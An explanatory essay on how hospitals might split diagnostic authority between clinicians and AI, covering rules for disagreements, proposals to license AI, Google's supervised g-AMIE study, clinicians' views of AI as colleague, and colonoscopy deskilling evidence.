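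Another objection is that a physician seeking a second opinion may not want a debate, only to know whether they have missed something, and a reliable answer is enough for that. Kempt and Nagel reply that a second opinion is an assessment by an equal, not just another piece of evidence. This describes a consultation between colleagues fairly well, but it fits breast screening, which they use as an example, less well because the two readers may never talk to each other.

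Pozzi and colleagues raise practical problems with consulting another physician. In an emergency, the wait can harm the patient. The other physician may also suggest a third option, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving Dr Parker with three conflicting recommendations. A further human opinion also doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the 93 overruled cancers in the London experiment showed.

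### When the physician and the AI are both wrong

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justification too. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they have to discuss their reasons to find out. A physician usually can't do this with an AI. Jongsma and Sand conclude that Kempt and Nagel's own reasoning would require another physician even when the AI agrees. The AI would then save no time, which might be a good reason to reject the rule.

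In an invented case, a 60-year-old man with a tear in the wall of his aorta, the body's main artery, arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and a slightly abnormal heart tracing. The physician suspects a heart attack. The pain began suddenly and spread to his back, but the physician doesn't ask about this or compare the blood pressure in his two arms. The AI receives the history and test results without the physician's diagnosis, and it also ranks a heart attack as the most likely cause. Because they agree, the rule of disagreement allows the physician to proceed and give him blood thinners, which could make bleeding from the tear worse.

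Pozzi and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer "false confirmation." It can make a clinician more confident in a mistake. Asking the AI for its reasons might not have helped this patient, because the AI would probably have cited the same chest pain and heart tracing. A second physician who only read the record might have made the same mistake. The patient needed someone to ask another question or measure the blood pressure in his other arm.

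How often this happens depends on how correlated the two readers' errors are. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 women, 80 of them with cancer, and two readers who each have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, but one reader is now an AI. In the right-hand column, the readers' errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.5 both among women with cancer and among women without it.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors (φ = 0.5) |
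|---|---|---|
| Women on whom the readers disagree | 968 | 484 |
| Cancers among them | 26 | 13 |
| Women whom both readers clear | 8,956 | 9,198 |
| Cancers among them | 3 | 10 |

If the human and the AI make errors independently, referring their disagreements to another human sends on 26 of the 29 cancers that at least one of them missed. Rechecking everyone they both cleared would take almost 9,000 extra readings and find at most three more. If their errors are correlated, referring disagreements covers only 13 of 23 missed cancers. The objection therefore matters most when the human and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

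A hospital can justify relying on agreement without reviewing every case. Jongsma and Sand suggest training physicians to watch for a decline in the AI's accuracy and for poor-quality data. The hospital could also require specific checks before dangerous treatments, even when everyone agrees. Checking for a torn aorta before giving blood thinners could have saved the man in the example.

### The case for deferring to the AI

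Pozzi and colleagues trace the argument for deference to AI to Grote and Berens (2020) and Bjerring and Busch (2021). Grote and Berens imagined a dermatologist and an AI that disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. They thought deferring to the AI would seem reasonable because it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Bjerring and Busch argued that physicians have an epistemic duty to follow an AI that is superior to them, but worried that this would undermine patient-centred medicine.

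A more recent argument, from a group that includes the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, relies on test results. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they predict that AI will continue to surpass physicians at diagnosis and treatment decisions, while physicians lose skills by relying on it. Medical Economics reports their central claim that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. They cite the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found this pattern on average.

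A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The clinician overrides a share *c* of its wrong answers, correcting each one, and a share *w* of its right answers. Overrides improve overall accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × w

The left side is the share of cases in which the clinician corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the clinician replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. The table assumes that the clinician catches half of the AI's errors.

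| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of correct answers the clinician can override before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

Suppose an AI is 99% accurate. A clinician who catches half of its errors but wrongly overrides one in 100 of its correct answers introduces about twice as many errors as they correct. In this case, the right to override can harm patients as well as protect them.

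Three Mile Island also supports this argument, because the operators made the accident worse by switching off pumps that the automatic system had started. Pozzi and colleagues give another example from outside medicine, a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park in England. Five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to patients harmed by wrongful overrides of medical AI.

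However, the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. It also requires the AI's accuracy on the kind of answer the clinician might override, because an AI can be right about almost every woman it clears but wrong about most of those it flags. In the London experiment, deferring to every flag would have sent thousands of healthy women for tests.

Pozzi and colleagues also argue that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs compared with physicians. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform physicians who use the same AI, but adds that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. These are good reasons for caution now, but they would be much weaker if trials in ordinary clinics showed that an AI did better without human overrides.

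### Rules between the two extremes

A hospital can use rules other than always trusting the clinician or always trusting the AI. The table below applies several rules to the thyroid nodule, first as Toro-Tobon describes it and then with the clinician's and the AI's opinions reversed.

| Rule | The clinician sees a harmless cyst, the AI suspects cancer | The clinician suspects cancer, the AI sees a harmless cyst |
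|---|---|---|
| The clinician always decides | No biopsy | Biopsy |
| The AI always decides | Biopsy | No biopsy |
| Rule of disagreement | Another physician gives an opinion | Another physician gives an opinion |
| Authority by type of case | Depends on who has authority over such nodules | Depends on who has authority over such nodules |
| The AI can force a review when it suspects disease | Another physician reviews the nodule | Biopsy |
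| The clinician must give a written reason for an override | No biopsy, with a reason on file | Biopsy, with a reason on file |

**Authority by type of case.** *Balancing Innovation and Control* recommends human oversight in proportion to the harm a patient could suffer. But potential harm alone can't determine who should decide, because high-risk cases are also where an AI more accurate than clinicians would prevent the most harm. A hospital also needs to know how accurate the AI is on each type of case and whether clinicians' overrides improve diagnoses. It would still have to settle who sorts the cases.

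One option is to let the AI force a review, so that a clinician can't dismiss a possible disease alone. The AI in GEMINI had this power, and the AI in one group of the EDITH trial has it for very high scores. The AI still can't order treatment or close a case. This arrangement also requires less vigilance from clinicians. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about AI that would require constant cross-checking, and preferred AI that checks human readings for errors. However, forced reviews add work, and reviewers may dismiss a correct warning. The rule also doesn't address a clinician's false alarms.

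*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured procedures for overriding the AI. Requiring a written reason for each override would help a hospital learn why clinicians reject the AI's opinion and whether their reasons are good. But if only overrides require paperwork, a tired clinician has an incentive to accept the AI's answer. A fairer rule would also require a reason when a clinician replaces their own recorded diagnosis with the AI's, so that they have to justify either choice.

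A forced review seems the best of these for screening, where a missed cancer can be very serious and there is usually time for another look. It would work less well in an emergency, where a hospital may have to decide in advance whose opinion to follow.

### What patients want

*Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 34 patients in Germany. Participants imagined that they might have a serious illness such as multiple sclerosis and needed a scan. All but three said they would choose a radiology practice that used AI, as long as physicians interpreted the findings and made the final diagnosis. One participant preferred fully automated AI in every case.

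Participants then considered what they would do if their physician doubted the AI's diagnosis. Only one would have trusted the AI and gone ahead with treatment, and a minority would have trusted the physician without reservation. Most wanted a third opinion, nearly always involving another physician. Their preference closely resembles the rule of disagreement.

Many participants also wanted the physician to examine the images independently, rather than just check whether the AI's answer seemed plausible. They valued physicians' intuition, flexibility and knowledge of the whole person, and they wanted a physician who felt responsible for them. But they feared that physicians would rely on the AI and lose their skills. Participants were about evenly divided on whether it mattered that nobody could explain the AI's result, as long as the AI had proved more accurate.

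The groups were small, and 30 of the 34 participants had qualified for university. Participants were also unusually comfortable with technology, which may have made them more favourable to AI. The discussions took place between November 2022 and June 2023, so they can't reflect experience with newer systems. Focus groups are useful for finding out why people hold their views, but not for estimating how many people share them.

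Larger surveys cited by Karger also show support for a human role. In one on skin cancer, 94% of patients favoured AI as support for a physician and 41% favoured it as a stand-alone system. In another, on mammography, 71% preferred AI as a second opinion and only 4% accepted it alone. In a survey of physicians by the network Sermo, reported by EMARKETER, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority, although they have a personal interest in the answer.

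None of this shows which rule produces the most accurate diagnoses. Some patients want a physician to decide because they expect the physician to catch the AI's errors, and they might change their minds if they learned that physicians' overrides usually made things worse. Others want a person to take responsibility for their care, and evidence of better accuracy might not change that preference. A more informative survey would tell patients how often overrides had helped and harmed people in their situation, then ask who should make the final decision.

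## The AI as trainee, colleague or teacher

Designers and critics often compare a diagnostic AI to a trainee who needs supervision, a colleague with a second opinion, or a teacher who can guide less experienced clinicians. The choice of comparison affects how much authority people think the AI should have. A supervisor can overrule a trainee, two colleagues have to take each other's reasons seriously, and a student usually accepts a teacher's correction.

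### How residents earn independence

People who want AI to work under a physician tend to compare it to a trainee. A resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training, and teaching hospitals give residents more independence one task at a time, a process called entrustment. For example, a resident might watch a supervisor drain fluid from a patient's chest, then do it with the supervisor in the room, and later with the supervisor available by phone. A resident trusted to treat pneumonia alone at night may still need help treating heart failure.

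In *I became a good doctor by doing it badly first*, the Canadian gastroenterologist Grover describes his training in 2002. He and the other trainees took the histories, proposed diagnoses and placed the orders. Their supervisor listened and asked questions, but took over only when someone was about to make a mistake that mattered.

Grover (2026), in *The AI agent-augmented physician*, applies a similar scale to AI. A physician might glance at an AI's draft prescription for a stable patient's blood pressure tablets, but check every detail of a proposed insulin change for a patient with complicated diabetes. AI would take no part in a conversation with a dying patient's family. Grover adds that a physician may not know in advance how much checking a task needs.

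### Proposals to license AI

Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that regulators license generative AI much as they license clinicians. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they reason that the FDA's rules for medical software work best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one narrow task. But one company may build a language model, another may adapt it for medicine and a third may add features, which leaves it unclear who is accountable. The table shows the main parallels they draw.

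| | Human clinician | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, national exams and supervised training | Tests of specific skills, then a supervised pilot at an accredited centre |
| What the licence covers | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | Approved functions, patients and degree of independence |
| Local control | Hospital grants privileges and reviews results | Hospital committee sets local limits and can switch the model off |
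| Later checks | Continuing education and periodic assessment | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Board can require retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence | Board can require changes to the model, or suspend or revoke the licence |

Ideally, a new federal board would run this system. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI had a restricted licence or performed a high-risk function, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained independence. However, a developer could avoid liability by never applying for more independence, even if its AI worked well enough to deserve it.

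In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye call the proposal a "clever thought experiment". They like its flexibility because language models have many uses and change over time. However, they think some central regulation will be necessary to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. They also think it is unclear who would take responsibility for an AI's decisions and errors, and they doubt whether bodies like medical boards could develop enough expertise in AI.

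Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more ambitious version in April 2026. Their licence is mainly for AI that would work with little or no human supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. To work there, an AI would have to:

1. Score at least as high as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams.
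2. Treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases.
3. Obtain a licence for specific tasks in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone.
4. Renew the licence every one or two years, with monitoring in between.

Bergman and coauthors argue that AI that only assists physicians can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of them, because each AI would still need a physician. They want Congress to create a federal office, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. They would still expect each hospital to test an AI on its own patients, since good results reported by a vendor may not hold elsewhere.

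The exams are the weakest part of the plan. A human who passes them has also spent years examining patients, and an AI that does well on written questions may do much worse when it has to interview the patient itself. The supervised period is a better test, but it would have to be long. To be 95% confident that an AI misses a dangerous illness in fewer than one patient in 1,000, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 consecutive cases and find no such miss. Even then, they would learn little about how the AI handles rare conditions that none of those patients had.

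### A physician supervising Google's AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a detailed version of the trainee arrangement. They adapted Google's medical conversation system, AMIE, into g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. A separate AI checks every message for such advice before the patient sees it.

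After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both, along with the full conversation, at a convenient time. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

The study used 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians early in their careers interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know whether a human or the AI had done each interview.

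| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Interviews without personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages the supervisor approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases in which the supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

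The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because a very good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than to get better. The independent physicians who judged the edits may also have had different priorities from the supervisors. Still, the study provides no evidence that an experienced physician's approval makes this AI's diagnoses more accurate.

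The supervisors were more useful in improving g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, and they consistently corrected details it had made up or got wrong. In one case, g-AMIE had overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A supervisor with access to the conversation can find a mistake like this without being better than the AI at diagnosis overall.

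Supervising g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But they found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long, and some wanted easier ways to contact the patient. The comparison probably underestimates the human groups, because they had no training in this unusual way of working and physicians in particular are used to discussing a diagnosis as they interview. Everyone who wrote the study works for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

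### Where the trainee comparison fails

A resident whose supervisor corrects a mistake may avoid it with the next patient. In the AMIE study, the supervisors' edits changed the note but not the AI. Vedadi and colleagues themselves distinguish oversight that protects the quality of care from supervision that helps a doctor develop. A developer could use physicians' corrections to retrain a model, but the new version might get worse at something the hospital trusted the old one to do, so the hospital would have to test those tasks again.

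Residents also know some of their limits, and one who has never treated a condition can call the supervisor before acting. The rural clinic's AI would likewise have to hand over cases that looked serious or fell outside its licence, but it could do so only if it recognised them. Human self-knowledge is imperfect too. The early-career physicians in the AMIE study were usually more confident in their assessments and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but independent raters did not find their work more complete.

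A licensing board could suspend an AI's licence, but the AI would not lose its livelihood or have to face the patient's family. Discipline can influence a model's future behaviour only through the people who build and use it. Unless a suspension penalises the developer, it therefore has little in common with suspending a clinician's licence.

An AI can also repeat one mistake many times. Suppose that 1,000 residents each see 2,000 patients a year and miss a dangerous illness in one patient in 1,000. Together they miss about 2,000 cases, as would an AI with the same miss rate that saw the same two million patients. But different residents tend to miss different cases, while the AI may fail every time an illness appears in a certain unusual form. A patient with that form would gain nothing by going to another clinic that used the same AI. However, once the developer finds and fixes the problem,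 every clinic benefits, whereas nobody can correct 1,000 residents at once.

### Supervising an AI that is more accurate

A resident's supervisor is normally better at diagnosis than the resident. But if the AI makes better diagnoses than its supervisor, the supervisor may do more harm than good by reading every case and changing whatever looks wrong, as seems to have happened in the AMIE study.

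Hospitals already supervise people who are more skilled than their supervisors. A hospital's quality committee may have no member who can operate as well as its best heart surgeon, but it can compare the surgeon's death and complication rates with those elsewhere and restrict the surgeon's work if they rise. A hospital could supervise an AI in the same way, by checking its results on a sample of patients and deciding which tasks it may do. This finds problems more slowly than checking each case and doesn't protect a patient who is misdiagnosed today. It also requires reliable data on patients' later outcomes, which many hospitals don't collect.

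For individual cases, the supervisor could focus on what the AI is likely to get wrong. With g-AMIE, that would mean comparing the note with the conversation, deciding whether the patient needs urgent care and arranging follow-up. The supervisor would still have formal authority over the diagnosis, but could be required to seek new evidence by speaking to the patient, or get a second opinion from another physician, before replacing the leading diagnosis.

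### How clinicians see AI as a colleague

Clinicians often compare AI to a colleague. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues interviewed 30 people who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners and seven melanographers, who take and check images of patients' skin. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had already used AI to look for melanoma.

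The participants compared asking an AI for a second opinion to asking a colleague, but disagreed about what sort. One general practitioner said it was like having another person in the room and called it "swarm intelligence", because it had learned from so many cases. A dermatologist who had doubted their own judgment after using the AI called it "a less expert colleague, perhaps". Others treated it as an equal.

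These descriptions affect what happens when the AI disagrees with the clinician. Partridge and colleagues argue that a clinician who accepts the AI as the expert will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice. Participants were more comfortable overruling an AI they consulted only to check a decision or get a second opinion. An AI treated as a peer falls between these cases, since its disagreement gives the clinician a reason to reconsider the diagnosis but not to defer to the AI.

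A calculation shows how much difference the AI's accuracy should make. Suppose a dermatologist correctly decides whether a mole is a melanoma 85% of the time. The table shows how often the AI would be right when the two disagree, first if their errors are independent and then if they are correlated (φ = 0.5).

| AI's accuracy | Comparable to | AI right in a disagreement, independent errors | AI right in a disagreement, φ = 0.5 |
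|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | A less expert colleague | 35% | 21% |
| 85% | A peer | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | An expert | 77% | 97% |

Even the less expert AI is right in about a third of disagreements if its errors are independent of the dermatologist's. Removing a harmless mole is usually a minor procedure, while missing a melanoma can be fatal, so a one-in-three chance that the AI is right can justify another look. The direction of the disagreement also matters. One dermatologist said they would remove a worrying mole even if the AI considered it harmless. Other participants hoped the AI would help them avoid unnecessary removals, which would require also trusting it when it judged a mole harmless.

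The participants based their comparisons on experience with different products, some still in development, rather than on a calculation like this. An AI may also perform like an expert on one kind of mole and like a novice on another. Instead of using such comparisons, a hospital could tell clinicians how often the AI had been right in past disagreements about similar cases.

Many experienced participants used the AI mainly for reassurance after making up their minds. One melanographer said the AI might in theory catch something she had missed, but that this shouldn't happen if she had done her own assessment properly. Partridge and colleagues question whether clinicians who use AI this way are really collaborating with it. An AI consulted only for confirmation has very little influence on the diagnosis, however accurate it is.

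An AI also lacks much of what makes a colleague's opinion useful. A human colleague can feel whether a mole is rough or soft and ask the patient whether it itches. Colleagues share responsibility for bad advice, and over the years they learn which cases each of them judges well. A software update can make such knowledge about an AI outdated.

The interviews took place between October 2023 and February 2024, and the researchers found most participants through their own professional contacts. Clinicians in these countries see a lot of skin cancer, which may make them less willing to rely on AI. The interviews show how clinicians describe their work, which may differ from what they do. Partridge and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts.

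### Learning from an AI

The comparison with a teacher appeals to people who hope that AI will help inexperienced clinicians. It gives the AI more authority than comparing it to a trainee or colleague, because a learner often can't tell when the teacher is wrong. Several melanoma clinicians thought that beginners have the most to gain from an expert guide but lack the experience to recognise its mistakes. One dermatologist had expected AI to help mainly non-experts, but came to believe that only people with experience could use it safely.

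Experienced melanographers noticed that new staff relied heavily on the AI, and one participant admitted that she had too when she started. She relied on it less as she saw more patients. This suggests that early reliance doesn't always prevent learning, although she might have learned faster without the AI.

A good teacher also holds back answers so that the student has to think, as Grover's supervisor did. An ordinary diagnostic AI gives its answer immediately. Grover cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to an AI did 48% better on practice problems, but after losing access they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The students weren't learning medicine, but the experiment shows that students can do better work with an AI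 without learning more.

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, describe two ways besides deskilling in which AI could damage clinicians' skills:

- Never-skilling is a failure to develop an essential skill at all.
- Mis-skilling is learning to do something wrongly because the AI's errors or biases reinforce it.

Two risks are especially relevant to trainees. A medical student who always asks an AI for possible diagnoses may never learn to produce a list alone. Students may also miss the AI's errors. Abdulnour and colleagues mention a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to notice a language model's wrong answers to clinical cases.

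They advise human teachers to supervise how learners use AI. They want clinicians who teach to explain critical thinking, assess it and demonstrate it in their own work, so that learners know when a familiar routine is enough and when an unfamiliar problem requires them to stop and reason. They accept that AI can usefully take over routine tasks, but see much more danger in letting it do a learner's clinical reasoning. Grover summarises their approach as treating a trainee's use of AI as an opportunity to teach, not something to forbid.

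Suppose a resident shows a supervisor an AI's diagnosis of asthma in a breathless patient. The supervisor could ask what the resident suspected before using the AI, which findings support asthma and what result would count against it. They could then look for those findings together. If the resident can't answer the questions, the supervisor has found a gap in the resident's reasoning that the AI's correct diagnosis would have hidden.

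Grover also recommends training exercises in which an AI makes subtle mistakes for the learner to find. He suggests assessing both whether learners can do the task themselves and whether they trust the AI when they should.

Grover's larger concern is that an AI trainee could displace human ones. Residents provide cheap labour for a hospital and receive an education in return. If an AI takes the histories and proposes the diagnoses, the hospital may become more efficient, but its residents may get less practice at both. Grover claims that AI already performs better than a first-year resident. His evidence comes mostly from exams, written cases and simulations, so it doesn't show that an AI could do a resident's whole job. But his concern applies even if an AI can do only part of the job, because that part may include the tasks from which residents learn most.

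### Colonoscopy without AI after using it

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the large bowel. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Several AI systems can mark possible growths on screen during the examination.

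Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI's introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

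Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and attentive without it. However, the comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The reason for the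 examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

Other results in the study are reasons for caution. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. If the AI helped as much as earlier trials suggested, the patients may have changed, or the doctors' own performance may have fallen by more than the AI could make up for. The detection rate fell most at the centre where it had started highest, as would happen if that initial rate had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a greater risk of cancer, did not change.

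*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this Polish study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

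| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The two countries used different measures of detection, so only the changes within each column are comparable. AI clearly helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on. Their rate later fell to 36.3%, which was still higher than at the start, but almost all of that difference disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.34). There is therefore no clear sign that the AI taught them anything.

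However, the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. On average, the less experienced doctors began the last phase about a year and a half after the first, and they would normally have improved with practice over that time. Their rate stayed level, which could mean that they failed to develop skill they would otherwise have gained. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

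Pedersen and colleagues propose that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on AI might make doctors less attentive, and the effect might fade once they have to work without it. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a habit rather than lost a skill. That would be better news for a hospital that stops using AI than for one whose doctors use it most days and sometimes have to manage without it.

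Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced AI. As in Norway, the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

### What lost skill would do to the right to override

A clinician needs diagnostic skill to recognise when an AI is wrong. Grover points to a paradox that the AI company Anthropic has described among its own software engineers: supervising an AI requires the same skills that people may lose by relying on it.

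In the earlier calculation, a clinician who catches half the errors of an AI that is 95% accurate corrects 25 errors in every 1,000 cases. If the clinician also overrides 2% of the AI's correct answers, that adds 19 errors, so the overrides prevent 6 errors overall. If the clinician's skill declines and they correct only 40% of the AI's errors, they remove 20 and still add 19, a net reduction of 1. If they also begin to override 4% of correct answers, they add 38 errors, and patients would be better off if the clinician never overrode the AI.

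The clinician would keep formal authority but lose the skill that justified it. The hospital might not notice, since how often clinicians override the AI doesn't show who was right.

Never-skilling could cause the same problem more slowly. Arbitrators in breast screening have usually read many thousands of mammograms. If AI takes over much of that reading, a programme with enough experts today may have too few in 20 years. England requires every reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, which offers some protection, but with fewer cases to share, the programme could train fewer readers.

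Regular work without AI may not be enough to maintain clinicians' skills, since the Polish doctors had AI-free days and still found fewer adenomas on them. A hospital should therefore also test clinicians without AI on cases with known answers and compare their results over time. It could then make the right to override the AI depend on demonstrated skill, as hospitals do with a resident's independence. A clinician who fell below the standard could still challenge the AI's diagnosis, but would need a second clinician's agreement to replace it.
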